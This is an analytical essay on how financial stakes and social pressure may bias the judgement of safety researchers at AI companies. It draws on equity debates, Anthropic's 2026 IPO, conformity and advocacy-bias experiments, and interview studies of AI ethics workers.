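To hedge a stake, a person has to know its size, find something that gains when the stake loses, find someone to take the other side, and know when the gains and losses balance. Ruth's stake in the share price is easy to measure, because she loses $4,000 for every dollar the price falls. She doesn't need to predict how far a cancelled release would push the price down, since the put pays more if the price falls further. There is no similar measure of how much her colleagues influence her estimates. A change in her estimate after a discussion might only reflect what she learned, and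 it wouldn't include any influence they had on her before the discussion.

An offsetting position is even harder to find. Ruth could spend her weekends with critics of the company, who would admire her for objecting. But their admiration wouldn't replace the goodwill of the person at the next desk the way $80,000 from an option replaces $80,000 lost on shares. The two groups would also influence her at different times, so she might end up agreeing with whoever she had talked to last, and her colleagues would be in the room when the team made its decision.

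An investor with a large portfolio can usually take over Ruth's exposure to her shares, because a share pays the same to whoever owns it, but nobody can take over her exposure to what her team thinks of her. Her salary is easier to insure. She would still miss her friends if she were dismissed for objecting, but she would have much less reason to fear dismissal if another organisation guaranteed her a job at the same pay.

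It is also easier to tell when a financial interest has been fully offset. The hedge is complete when Ruth would be equally rich whichever answer she gave, and an accountant could check this without knowing anything about the model. Her colleagues could perhaps remove her wish to please them by thinking equally well of her whatever she concluded. But they also influence her by telling her things, some of which are true and important, and she would be foolish to discount those. To correct for their influence exactly, she would have to know how much the evidence alone should have changed her mind, and if she knew that, she would already have the right answer.

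Financial and social influence therefore differ mostly in degree. Turner struggled to find a workable hedge for ordinary Google shares, and a job guarantee can insure part of a social stake. They differ in kind because social influence has no known neutral point. Ruth can cancel a financial reason to want a particular answer without losing any evidence, but her colleagues affect both what she wants and what she knows. When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he planned to stay in touch with people of varied views. Such precautions might still reduce colleagues' influence, but he would have no way to tell how much was left.

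Employers can also avoid creating a financial interest by paying safety researchers in cash rather than equity. The social interest is unavoidable because researchers have to work with colleagues.

### The dispute over equity

The reader who asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity had earlier proposed that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash. The reader was worried in both cases because nearly everyone at these companies, including the people who decide whether a model is safe, receives a large part of their pay in equity.

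One participant in the discussion estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers earn about $800,000 to $900,000 a year, roughly two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand people would cost $600 million a year. Another participant pointed out that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. Replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year, which a frontier company could easily afford.

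Deciding who counts as an evaluator may be harder. The person who runs a test affects the verdict, but so do the manager who chose the test and the executive who decides what to do about the result. Executives also tend to hold the most equity. A separate pay scale for evaluators would make people more reluctant to move into or out of evaluation work.

The strongest objection raised to paying evaluators in cash rather than equity was that it could make them less credible to their colleagues. If an evaluator holds as much equity as her colleagues and still recommends a step that would cut its value, they can see that she would lose money by it. They may also listen more readily to someone who seems to be one of them. The person who raised this objection still favoured cash, given how AI companies actually operate.

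The risk of losing money by objecting makes a warning more credible only if it deters mistaken people more than it deters people who are right. Suppose 20 evaluators have concerns and ten of them are right. If the risk silences eight of the mistaken ones and two of the others, ten people object and eight of them are right. Their warnings are more reliable, but two real dangers go unreported. If it silences five from each group, the warnings are no more reliable than before, and five dangers go unreported. People with weak evidence might be the first to keep quiet, but so might people with large mortgages, whether or not they are right.

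The person who made the cash proposal replied that a company should act on an evaluator's estimate according to rules set in advance, and that its risk management is broken if the outcome depends on how loyal she seems or how much she has sacrificed. The other side agreed, but didn't expect companies to fix this soon.

The best arrangement may also depend on whom the researcher needs to persuade. In the later discussion of Carlsmith's decision, one commenter thought that equity could help an employee persuade colleagues, because she could honestly tell them that they all stood to lose. Outsiders struggle to tell what is good for a company, and many already believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they would find a researcher with no stake more convincing. One of Turner's commenters suspected that Google would be slightly more likely to give power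 to people with a stake in its share price, whereas Habryka would have trusted Turner more with a decision to stop if Turner had already given up his stake.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and could bias safety evaluations. It could also lead someone who understood the facts to act against the world's interest because doing the right thing would lose them money. He took the equity anyway, at least for the time being. The sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, but he also gave weight to security, his family, freedom to change careers and the chance to fund his own projects. He said openly that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He planned to keep thinking about it and to give up the equity if he later decided he should.

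He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If safety researchers had to refuse equity without compensation, their jobs would pay much less than jobs making AI more capable, and some strong researchers would choose the better-paid work. That is a good argument against expecting individuals to take a pay cut, but not against replacing their equity with cash of equal value.

However, cash offered in place of shares matches their value only on the day the company grants it. 董 reported in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that Anthropic's valuation had risen from about $4 billion to $965 billion in three years. An employee who chose cash at the start would have missed a roughly 240-fold rise, though the gain per share was smaller because the company issued new shares. Few people would willingly give up the chance of such a gain, which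 also makes the conflict of interest so large.

Another Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that it had little effect on their decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. They weren't sure they had ever thought about the equity when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. They thought the distortions from a person's social and professional surroundings were "vastly larger", and that choosing to live in Berkeley rather than San Francisco, for example, easily mattered ten times as much. They also listed their own likely sources of bias, including having a secure, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and enjoying being in the know.

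Someone objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, so it proves little that the employee never thought about the money. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to suspect this, but remained confident. They made a better argument about donations, which was that other employees with similar charitable priorities held far more equity, so the employee would have had almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without owning any. If that is right, giving up their own shares would remove little of this bias.

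Habryka and the Anthropic employee have different views of AI companies and different interests, yet both think social influence is stronger than financial influence. Their agreement is some evidence for this, although both were judging from experience and belong to overlapping communities. They disagree about what to do. The employee thought equity was a strange place to intervene when there were easier improvements elsewhere, while Habryka wanted to remove the financial distortion because that seemed easy to do. His case looks stronger where an employer offers cash or allows hedging than where a researcher would have to give up a large part of her pay.

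### After Anthropic's shares began trading

Anthropic's shares were priced at $83 and began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that they ended the first day at just over $97. Employees now have a public price for their stake every trading day, which makes the stake easier to measure but may also make it harder to forget.

Staff can also sell some of their shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them have to use a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. If Ruth held $400,000 of vested Anthropic shares, a 20% fall in the price would lose her $80,000. Selling the first 10% beforehand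 would reduce that loss to $72,000, and also selling the next 35% at the same price would reduce it to $44,000. She would still be exposed to a fall in the value of any unvested shares.

The people with the most influence over releases have to wait longest to sell their shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that sales are restricted for up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to 365 days for the co-founders. The co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Canelakes describes this pledge as voluntary and revocable. Until the co-founders sell, their wealth and the amount they can give away will depend on the share price.

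Selling plans make it difficult for a safety researcher who finds a serious flaw to sell her shares before raising the alarm. But a sale scheduled for next month gives her a new reason to hope that nothing alarming comes out before then. She also has to protect herself against a fall in the share price before she knows what she will find, because trading on a secret test result that could cut the price by 20% would probably be illegal.

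Once a company is publicly listed, its staff can in principle also hedge with ordinary options or short sales. But the rules Mint describes cover only selling, and Anthropic could forbid its staff to hedge, as Google does. Agreements that stop insiders selling after a listing commonly forbid hedging too.

Even if Ruth sold all her shares, her colleagues would still own theirs. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly have combined holdings of $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, although the distribution is probably very uneven. A 20% fall would cost the average employee almost $9 million. A researcher with no shares would still know that her advice could cost her colleagues that much.

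## Laboratory experiments on group pressure and biased judgement

Habryka and the Anthropic employee both thought social influence was stronger than financial influence, but neither had measured it. An experimenter can assign people to groups or roles at random and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference must come from the group or the role. The participants in these experiments were mostly students, with some auditors, and none was judging the safety of an AI system.

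### One person against a group

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards, one with a single line and one with three. Each student said aloud which of the three lines matched the single one. The wrong lines differed from it in length by at least three quarters of an inch. All but one of the students were secretly working for the experimenter, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student heard most of their answers before giving his own.

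People who match lines by length on their own make mistakes less than 1% of the time. When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the 123 students tested went along with it 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the students never gave in, while almost 11% went along with the group on ten or more of the 12 rounds, according to the British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance*.

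Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others had not wanted to spoil the results, or took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide, which is closer to preference falsification than to a change of belief. Some students also came to believe the majority but kept reporting what they saw because they felt obliged to. The error rate therefore doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, because it includes some who only pretended to agree and misses others who agreed without saying so.

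An experimenter can try to separate belief from pretence by letting the participant answer privately while everyone else answers aloud. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out two weaknesses in how researchers have done this. They have compared one group of people answering in public with a different group answering in private, which makes small differences hard to detect. Being the only person in the room who answers privately might also change how someone responds.

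The pressure depended more on unanimity than on the size of the group. Students made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but groups of up to 15 had little extra effect. When Asch gave the student a partner who answered correctly, errors fell to a quarter of their usual rate. The students felt warmly towards the partner but denied that he was the reason they had held out.

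A dissenting partner reduced the student's errors even when the partner was wrong. In one version, the partner chose a line further from the correct length than the majority's choice. The student's error rate still fell to 9%, although nobody else supported his answer.

Asch also tested the effect of losing the partner. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. The students' errors rose to about the level of those who had faced a unanimous group from the start. In another version, the partner left the room, saying he had an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less. If safety teams work the same way, a researcher with doubts loses more support when a colleague who shared them adopts the company's view than when that colleague resigns. But only 27 students took part in the first version, and resignation has the further drawback that the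 colleague can no longer object to later releases.

### Paying people to get the line right

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each participant sat with five people secretly working for the experimenters, who gave the wrong answer in six of ten rounds. Everyone received 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and a randomly chosen half also earned a franc for each correct answer. Participants without the bonus gave the wrong answer 33% of the time when the group did. The bonus reduced this to 25%.

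Participants did not necessarily believe the wrong answers they still gave, because everyone still answered aloud. A participant who saw which line was right could decide that a franc was too little to make up for looking foolish. Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger bonus would have reduced the errors further.

They also report that Bond and Smith combined 44 close replications of the original study and found an average error rate of 25%. That is well below the original 36.8% but still far above the error rate when people answer alone.

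Paying people for accuracy can make them follow the group more when questions are hard. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader summarise, 90 participants did eyewitness identification tasks alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. The chance of winning $20 for accuracy cut the error rate by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased conformity when it was hard. The sample was small, but Bhanot and Williamson got a similar result online. They showed 391 people the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and people chose that answer more often when they could earn money for being right.

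This makes sense if other people's answers are evidence. Someone who can see the line clearly gains nothing by copying. But if she barely remembers a face and wants to be right, she may do well to copy two people who seem sure, and she is misled here only because the experimenters planted them to give wrong answers. So a safety researcher who cares more about getting the answer right won't necessarily rely less on her colleagues.

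### Opinions

Franzen and Mader then asked their participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. For each question, the confederates all said yes in some sessions and all said no in others. When the confederates said yes, 72% of participants said that trade unions should have more power, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

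That gap overstates the effect of one group's pressure, because it compares people under pressure to say yes with people under pressure to say no, and nobody answered alone. If both pressures were equally strong, each moved answers by about 19 points. In an older study by Crutchfield, 19% of people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those under group pressure. The two conditions had 40 and 50 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

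*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) reports an experiment in a setting more like a workplace. Some of the 58 participants discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, and 38% of them changed their opinion, compared with 8% of a group that received written information against their view. However, people in a discussion hear arguments as well as opinions, so some participants may have been persuaded by a good argument rather than by group pressure.

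Mallinson and Hatemi also note that an earlier attempt to reproduce the line-judgement results with a more ambiguous prompt had mixed success. Ambiguity alone does not guarantee that people will follow a group.

### Taking a side

Having a side to defend can bias people even when no group is pressing them. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on this. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge who had read the same material had awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560.

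The motorcyclists' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the drivers', although both sides had the same evidence and a reason to be accurate. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment with 98 business students. The average gap between the two sides was $21,783, compared with $4,676 among pairs who had first listed the weaknesses in their own case.

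Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle. This alone doesn't prove that bias prevented agreement, since stubborn people might both make extreme guesses and refuse to compromise. The researchers therefore varied when participants learned their roles, a design that *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains for students. Some knew their side before they read the case, while others read it and made their guesses first, so they could not read the evidence with a side in mind. Pairs who knew their sides from the start reached fewer settlements.

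That result looks weaker now. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their data were more consistent with no effect than with the original effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems to overstate the result. However, the doubt concerns how often pairs settle, and there is broader evidence that people's guesses favour their own side. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, assigned 468 law students to one side or the other of an injury case and found that this bias was stronger in students who disliked ambiguity.

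### Whether people believe their own biased answers

An adviser to a seller may quote a high price without believing it. To find out what she believes, an experimenter can ask her again in private and pay her for being right. If she was misreporting on purpose, she now has good reason to give her honest estimate, and the bias should disappear. If it remains, she probably believes what she said.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran an experiment with 112 people in groups of four. In each group a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a company, and each had an agent to advise them. The agents first gave advice that both buyer and seller could read. Then they wrote down a valuation for the experimenters alone, and earned $3 if it came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million.

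In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. This gap of $7.8 million was slightly larger than the gap in their public advice, so the agents seem to have believed what they told their clients. Three dollars is a small reward, and some agents may have repeated the figure they had just argued for. But Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers predicted a court's ruling, and even offering €100 for accuracy didn't reduce the bias.

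Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others depended on the client for future business. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing by favouring their client, so taking a side was enough to bias them.

This is much weaker evidence that money doesn't matter. Each combination of side and pay scheme had only about nine agents, too few to detect a moderate effect. The agents also stood to gain only a few dollars, while employees of AI companies can have millions at stake.

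The agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. The sellers' agents estimated that it had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents estimated that it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together that accounts for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. Babcock and colleagues report that warning people about the bias didn't reduce it. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. The Anthropic employee who thought their equity had little effect on them could have made the same mistake.

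Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm. They gave them five difficult cases in which a company had proposed a way of presenting its accounts. They told half that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The auditors approved 29% of the proposals when the company was their client and 21% when the investor was. Age and years of experience made no difference.

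Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the auditors had no real client to lose. They also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form included the words "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

### Loyalty to an organisation

In their third experiment, Moore and colleagues varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. Private valuations again favoured the client, at $16.5 million for the sellers' agents and $11.3 million for the buyers'. How well the agents knew their clients had no significant effect. The bias was $1.4 million among agents who never met their clients and $3.5 million among the rest,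 but chance could explain that difference. Attachment to an employer develops over years and is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so the result doesn't show that friendship is harmless.

Other researchers have studied existing loyalties. Babcock and colleagues describe a study by Hastorf and Cantril, who asked students at Princeton and Dartmouth to count the fouls in a football game between the two universities. Students at each university counted fewer fouls by their own team than students at the other university did. This is a correlation between loyalty and judgement, because the students were not randomly assigned to a university and could have differed in other ways, such as what they had heard about the game beforehand.

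Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein surveyed experienced negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, asking which other school districts were comparable with theirs. Self-serving answers were correlated with failed negotiations. As Autor notes, some third factor could have caused both, and the negotiators may have answered strategically.

People may also conform more when the majority belongs to their own group. Ušto and colleagues found this effect when they repeated the line experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*.

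None of these experiments gave participants a moral reason to want a particular answer, so none tests the stay-ahead argument. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The theory is about accountants and their clients, and an altruistic mission might affect judgement differently.

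An idea in the 2010 paper suggests that a mission could influence people more than money does. Someone paid to argue a case can tell herself that she did it for the money, so she doesn't need to believe what she argued. Without that excuse, she may change her beliefs to match what she said. By this reasoning, a researcher who softens a warning for the good of the world would be more likely to end up believing the softer version than one who softens it to protect the value of her shares. The experiments didn't test this directly.

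### What carries over to safety researchers

The percentages from these experiments don't predict how many safety researchers would deny what is in front of them. But for most differences between the laboratory and a safety team, we can say whether each probably makes distortion stronger or weaker.

Franzen and Mader's participants were strangers to the rest of their group, whereas a researcher has to keep working with her colleagues, so disagreeing with them has greater consequences. The Bosnian result also suggests that people give more weight to a group they belong to. However, Franzen and Mader note that friends might tolerate dissent better than strangers do. Colleagues probably exert more pressure than strangers in general, but a team whose members trust each other could be an exception.

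Beliefs are probably easier to shift when a question has no clear answer. A student in the line experiment could see the right answer, whereas a researcher estimating the chance that a model will deceive its users has nothing so definite to rely on. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that extra background information made negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome more biased, perhaps because it gave them more material to choose from. A long risk assessment also contains plenty of material to choose from. But deferring to colleagues is also more reasonable when the answer is unclear, so more of any shift towards their views could be learning rather than a response to pressure.

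Expertise probably helps with some questions and not others. The auditors' experience didn't protect them, and Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of California trials in which experienced lawyers were as likely as others to reject a settlement better than what they later won. Babcock and colleagues explain that a lawyer would need many disappointing verdicts to discover her own bias, and could still blame the judges. A safety researcher soon finds out whether outsiders have broken a safeguard she trusted, so her judgement of safeguards should improve, but she gets no such feedback on whether a future system will cause a catastrophe.

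The effect of time is harder to predict. A session in Bern lasted about 40 minutes, but a researcher may spend years explaining her company's position to outsiders. People tend to believe what they have argued. Eigen and Listokin found that law students randomly assigned a side in a mock appeal competition believed, on average, that the law favoured that side. But over those years a researcher can also check her colleagues' claims, read their critics and see some of their predictions fail.

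Frontier companies are also less unanimous than Asch's groups. In November 2026, employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic told reporters that unreleased models were too unsafe. If a researcher knows that someone on her team has such doubts, she should find it much easier to disagree. But if the doubters speak only to reporters, and anonymously, she may still feel alone.

It is also unclear which way a safety researcher's role would bias her. The agents' clients had an obvious preference. Her employer wants to release the model, but her task may be to find out what is wrong with it. After months of trying to make a model misbehave, she might overrate the danger, much as the seller's agent overrated the company. A colleague who writes the case for release might underrate it.

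If so, a company could learn something by asking both the tester and the person who wrote the release case. In Moore and colleagues' second and third experiments, the two sides' private valuations averaged $13.7 million and $13.9 million, very close to the professors' $14 million. But those agents had equal and opposite reasons to be biased. The tester and the writer of the release case work for the same company, and if they both want the release to go ahead, averaging their estimates won't remove the bias they share.

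## Interviews and surveys of people who do this work

Researchers have interviewed employees to learn what happens when one of them asks a product team to postpone a launch. Experiments on how strangers respond to a group cannot measure this. Four studies published between 2019 and 2023 give the most detailed accounts, though none is about safety researchers at frontier companies. Three are about staff who worked on AI ethics or "responsible AI", which mostly meant problems such as bias and loss of privacy in ordinary products. The fourth is about software engineers in general.

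After a series of scandals, Silicon Valley companies began to appoint "ethics owners", people responsible for ethics across a company. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, studied how these people fitted into firms whose habits they had to question. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked people in similar jobs what helped and hindered them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, is about the gap between companies' published principles and their daily practice. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, left "ethics" undefined and asked engineers what had troubled them about their own work and what they had done about it.

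| Study | Who took part | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people, mostly team leaders, at companies with over 1,000 staff and offices in California | They had responsibility for ethics or had made it a personal mission |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people from 19 organisations, in late 2019 | Other participants recommended them |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, including four machine-learning staff who did not specialise in ethics | The researchers contacted over 150 people |
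| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom also gave interviews | They answered appeals on Twitter, programming websites and elsewhere |

These samples can't show how common any experience is. Widder and colleagues looked for people who had had an ethical concern. Rakova's participants recommended people they knew, who may have shared their frustrations. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached refused to take part, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements and some on the advice of company lawyers, so the employees under the tightest speech restrictions are probably missing.

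### Turning a concern into a product problem

Kate (a pseudonym), a doctoral student who had worked on ethics at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" at work. She told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product, because everyone could support that.

A machine-learning researcher in Widder and colleagues' study worried that his project, a system for identifying people in pictures, would lend itself to surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build a more limited system, which only checked whether two pictures showed the same person, by arguing that the team didn't have enough staff for the harder task. Some of Rakova's interviewees appealed instead to the company's reputation, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

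These tactics sometimes work, but they leave colleagues no better informed about the danger. The managers in the facial recognition case learned that they were short of staff. Once they had hired more people, they would have had no reason to avoid the original plan.

Some concerns also can't be argued convincingly on commercial grounds. James, a former intern at a company that depended on user engagement, told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by restraining it. He didn't think he ever saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept favouring engagement.

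Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners often limited themselves to what they thought the market would allow. The interviews don't show whether they had come to see only those measures as reasonable, which would be a form of distortion, or were asking for what they could get as a tactic while still believing that more was needed.

### What companies reward

Technology companies mostly judged staff by product launches and measures such as revenue and clicks. Of Rakova's 26 participants, 11 volunteered for their responsible-AI work outside their official jobs. One participant said many of the volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, somebody raised the difficulty of getting any measure of ethics into annual reviews.

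Such a measure is hard to devise. When one of Ali's participants showed engineers a tool for checking whether a model treated different groups fairly, the engineers asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and he had no answer. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) warns that relying on numbers in this work gives them authority at the expense of people's own experience of harm.

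Frequent reorganisations made things worse, because staff without formal authority relied on people they knew. James had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier teams had learned, which made it harder to avoid repeating their projects.

People in many jobs think their employer undervalues their work, and most of these interviewees were explaining why their own projects had struggled. But Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. A director they call Siva said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that such issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. However, academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

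Some companies did better. A few of Ali's participants described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project, with a committee to review sensitive cases, and they usually approved of the assessments.

### Who takes the risk, and who keeps quiet

Where no formal process could stop a launch, whoever noticed a problem had to argue against the launch personally. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, told Ali and colleagues that he left because, if a problem appeared around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to blow the whistle without protection. Many participants thought that people from marginalised groups were more likely to face this pressure, partly because their own experience of discrimination made it harder to say nothing.

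Several of Rakova's participants said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A data scientist who volunteered for responsible-AI work had seen ethical problems but struggled to get their managers and the responsible-AI team to communicate.

Widder's participants gave practical reasons for staying silent. They had families to support, or feared a bad reference. Immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs might have to leave the country if they lost those jobs and didn't quickly find new ones. One interviewee said a director told him that the aid sector was small and that his career in it was more or less over.

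A few people found it harder to object because the boss was friendly or the owners had tried to bond with them. One interviewee said working remotely made him feel less connected to his manager, so he cared less about the manager's opinion and found it easier to press his concern. Others, though, said trust and easy access to executives had helped them speak up. These are only a handful of remarks, but they suggest that a pleasant workplace can suppress dissent as well as encourage it.

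How companies received a concern also depended on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a possible fault in safety simulations for construction cranes. His company investigated at once and found a data entry error. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending itself. He felt that raising this would be useless, because he would be asking the founders to close the company and they would let him leave instead.

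### Newer surveys, and staff at frontier companies

More recent surveys of software workers have larger samples but less detail about each person's situation. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 68 of 181 respondents (38%) said they had been asked to contribute to software they considered unethical. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey by researchers in Oslo, in which over half of 421 developers regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Neither figure is specific to safety researchers, and respondents could have meant anything from a dangerous product to an intrusive advertisement.

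Evidence from inside frontier companies is thinner. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on workers' worries about safety. A co-author of the report told Perrigo that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate", a strong but unquantified claim.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, later interviewed current and former insiders about reporting channels. According to its *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's system. One interviewee felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI campaigns for better protection and chose which remarks to quote, so the quotes show that such distrust exists but not how widespread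 it is.

OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* describes an anonymous reporting line that the company opened in April 2024. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, which might not reassure an employee who fears quiet retaliation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave every company it graded zero for training staff to use the company's reporting system. That fits what AIWI heard, although a grade for a policy is not evidence of what employees know or believe.

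The same caution applies to the institute's broader safety grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades are based largely on public documents and reporting, plus a questionnaire that five of nine companies completed. The companies' answers give their official positions, which may differ from what their safety researchers would say in private.

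AIWI has also worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous staff survey, which was still open in June 2026. It is for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what stops people from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they could use. AIWI says it won't compare or rank the companies, so nobody can help their employer by giving flattering answers.

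Anonymity makes it difficult to keep impostors out. Respondents needn't name their employer, so AIWI includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It also looks for contradictory answers and unusual patterns in how people complete the form. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. This monitoring may be harmless, but the people most afraid of exposure are also the most likely to notice the inconsistency and leave the survey.

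### 80,000 Hours' advice

80,000 Hours warned about the influence of one's workplace in a 2023 career review, based on informal evidence. The organisation calls the review a "medium-depth investigation". For one of the two expert surveys behind it, staff chose 22 people they thought especially well informed and knew to hold a range of views. They asked whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should consider jobs that also make AI more capable, and eleven replied. 80,000 Hours attributed the workplace warning to "some experts" it had spoken to, without saying how many, and gave it as advice rather than as a finding from observing employees.

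The review recommends spending time with safety researchers outside the company, perhaps even during working hours. It advises against any financial or psychological situation that would make it hard to leave, and suggests having savings to cover at least six to twelve months. It also says that people who are more sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure probably shouldn't work at a leading AI company. This last piece of advice is sensible but hard to apply to oneself. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the agents recognised only about an eighth of the bias their role had caused.

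Another recommendation is to spend almost all of one's working time doing the job well, because colleagues take criticism more seriously from a high performer. This could make an employee more persuasive, but it could also give her a reason to postpone each objection until she has a better reputation, and by then she may no longer object.

### What people can report about themselves

Ruth, the invented adviser, could admit to an interviewer that she was hiding her doubts. But if she had drifted towards her colleagues' opinion without noticing, she would tell the interviewer that the evidence had reassured her.

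Even an anonymous survey would miss researchers whose views have drifted under workplace pressure without their noticing. Suppose that, of 100 safety researchers, 20 hide their doubts, 30 have drifted in this way and 50 do neither. If all of them answered honestly, 20% would report that the workplace affected what they said or believed, but the true figure would be 50%. If the company then introduced a reporting channel that 15 of the 20 trusted enough to stop hiding their doubts, the figure in the next survey would fall to 5%, although the workplace would still be affecting 35 people.

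Interviews can reveal a blind spot if the researcher has something to compare the answers with. Ali and colleagues could compare Siva's confidence with the published criticism of his company, although he may simply have been protecting its reputation. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, which draws on interviews with 40 developers, reports significant gaps between how they saw themselves and what their work was like. People may also notice an influence once it weakens, as the remote worker did. But he was looking back on a decision he was probably glad to have made, and Widder and colleagues warn that hindsight and the wish to look good can both bias such accounts.

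In all four of the older studies, people described presenting ethical concerns as business or product concerns. The later studies build on the earlier ones, so they are not fully independent. Metcalf's and Rakova's teams also interviewed people in a small profession at around the same time, and some interviewees may have spoken to both. Widder's participants provide a better check because they came from six continents and included people at small firms with no connection to the AI ethics profession.

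### From ethics staff to safety researchers

Rakova and colleagues excluded people whose jobs consisted only of research, so they probably left out those most like today's safety researchers. Their interviewees often worked alone or were unpaid for this part of their work, whereas frontier companies employ whole safety teams. Some of those teams also have company rules to support them. James had to prove that a product would cost his company money before the company would act, while OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model rated High.

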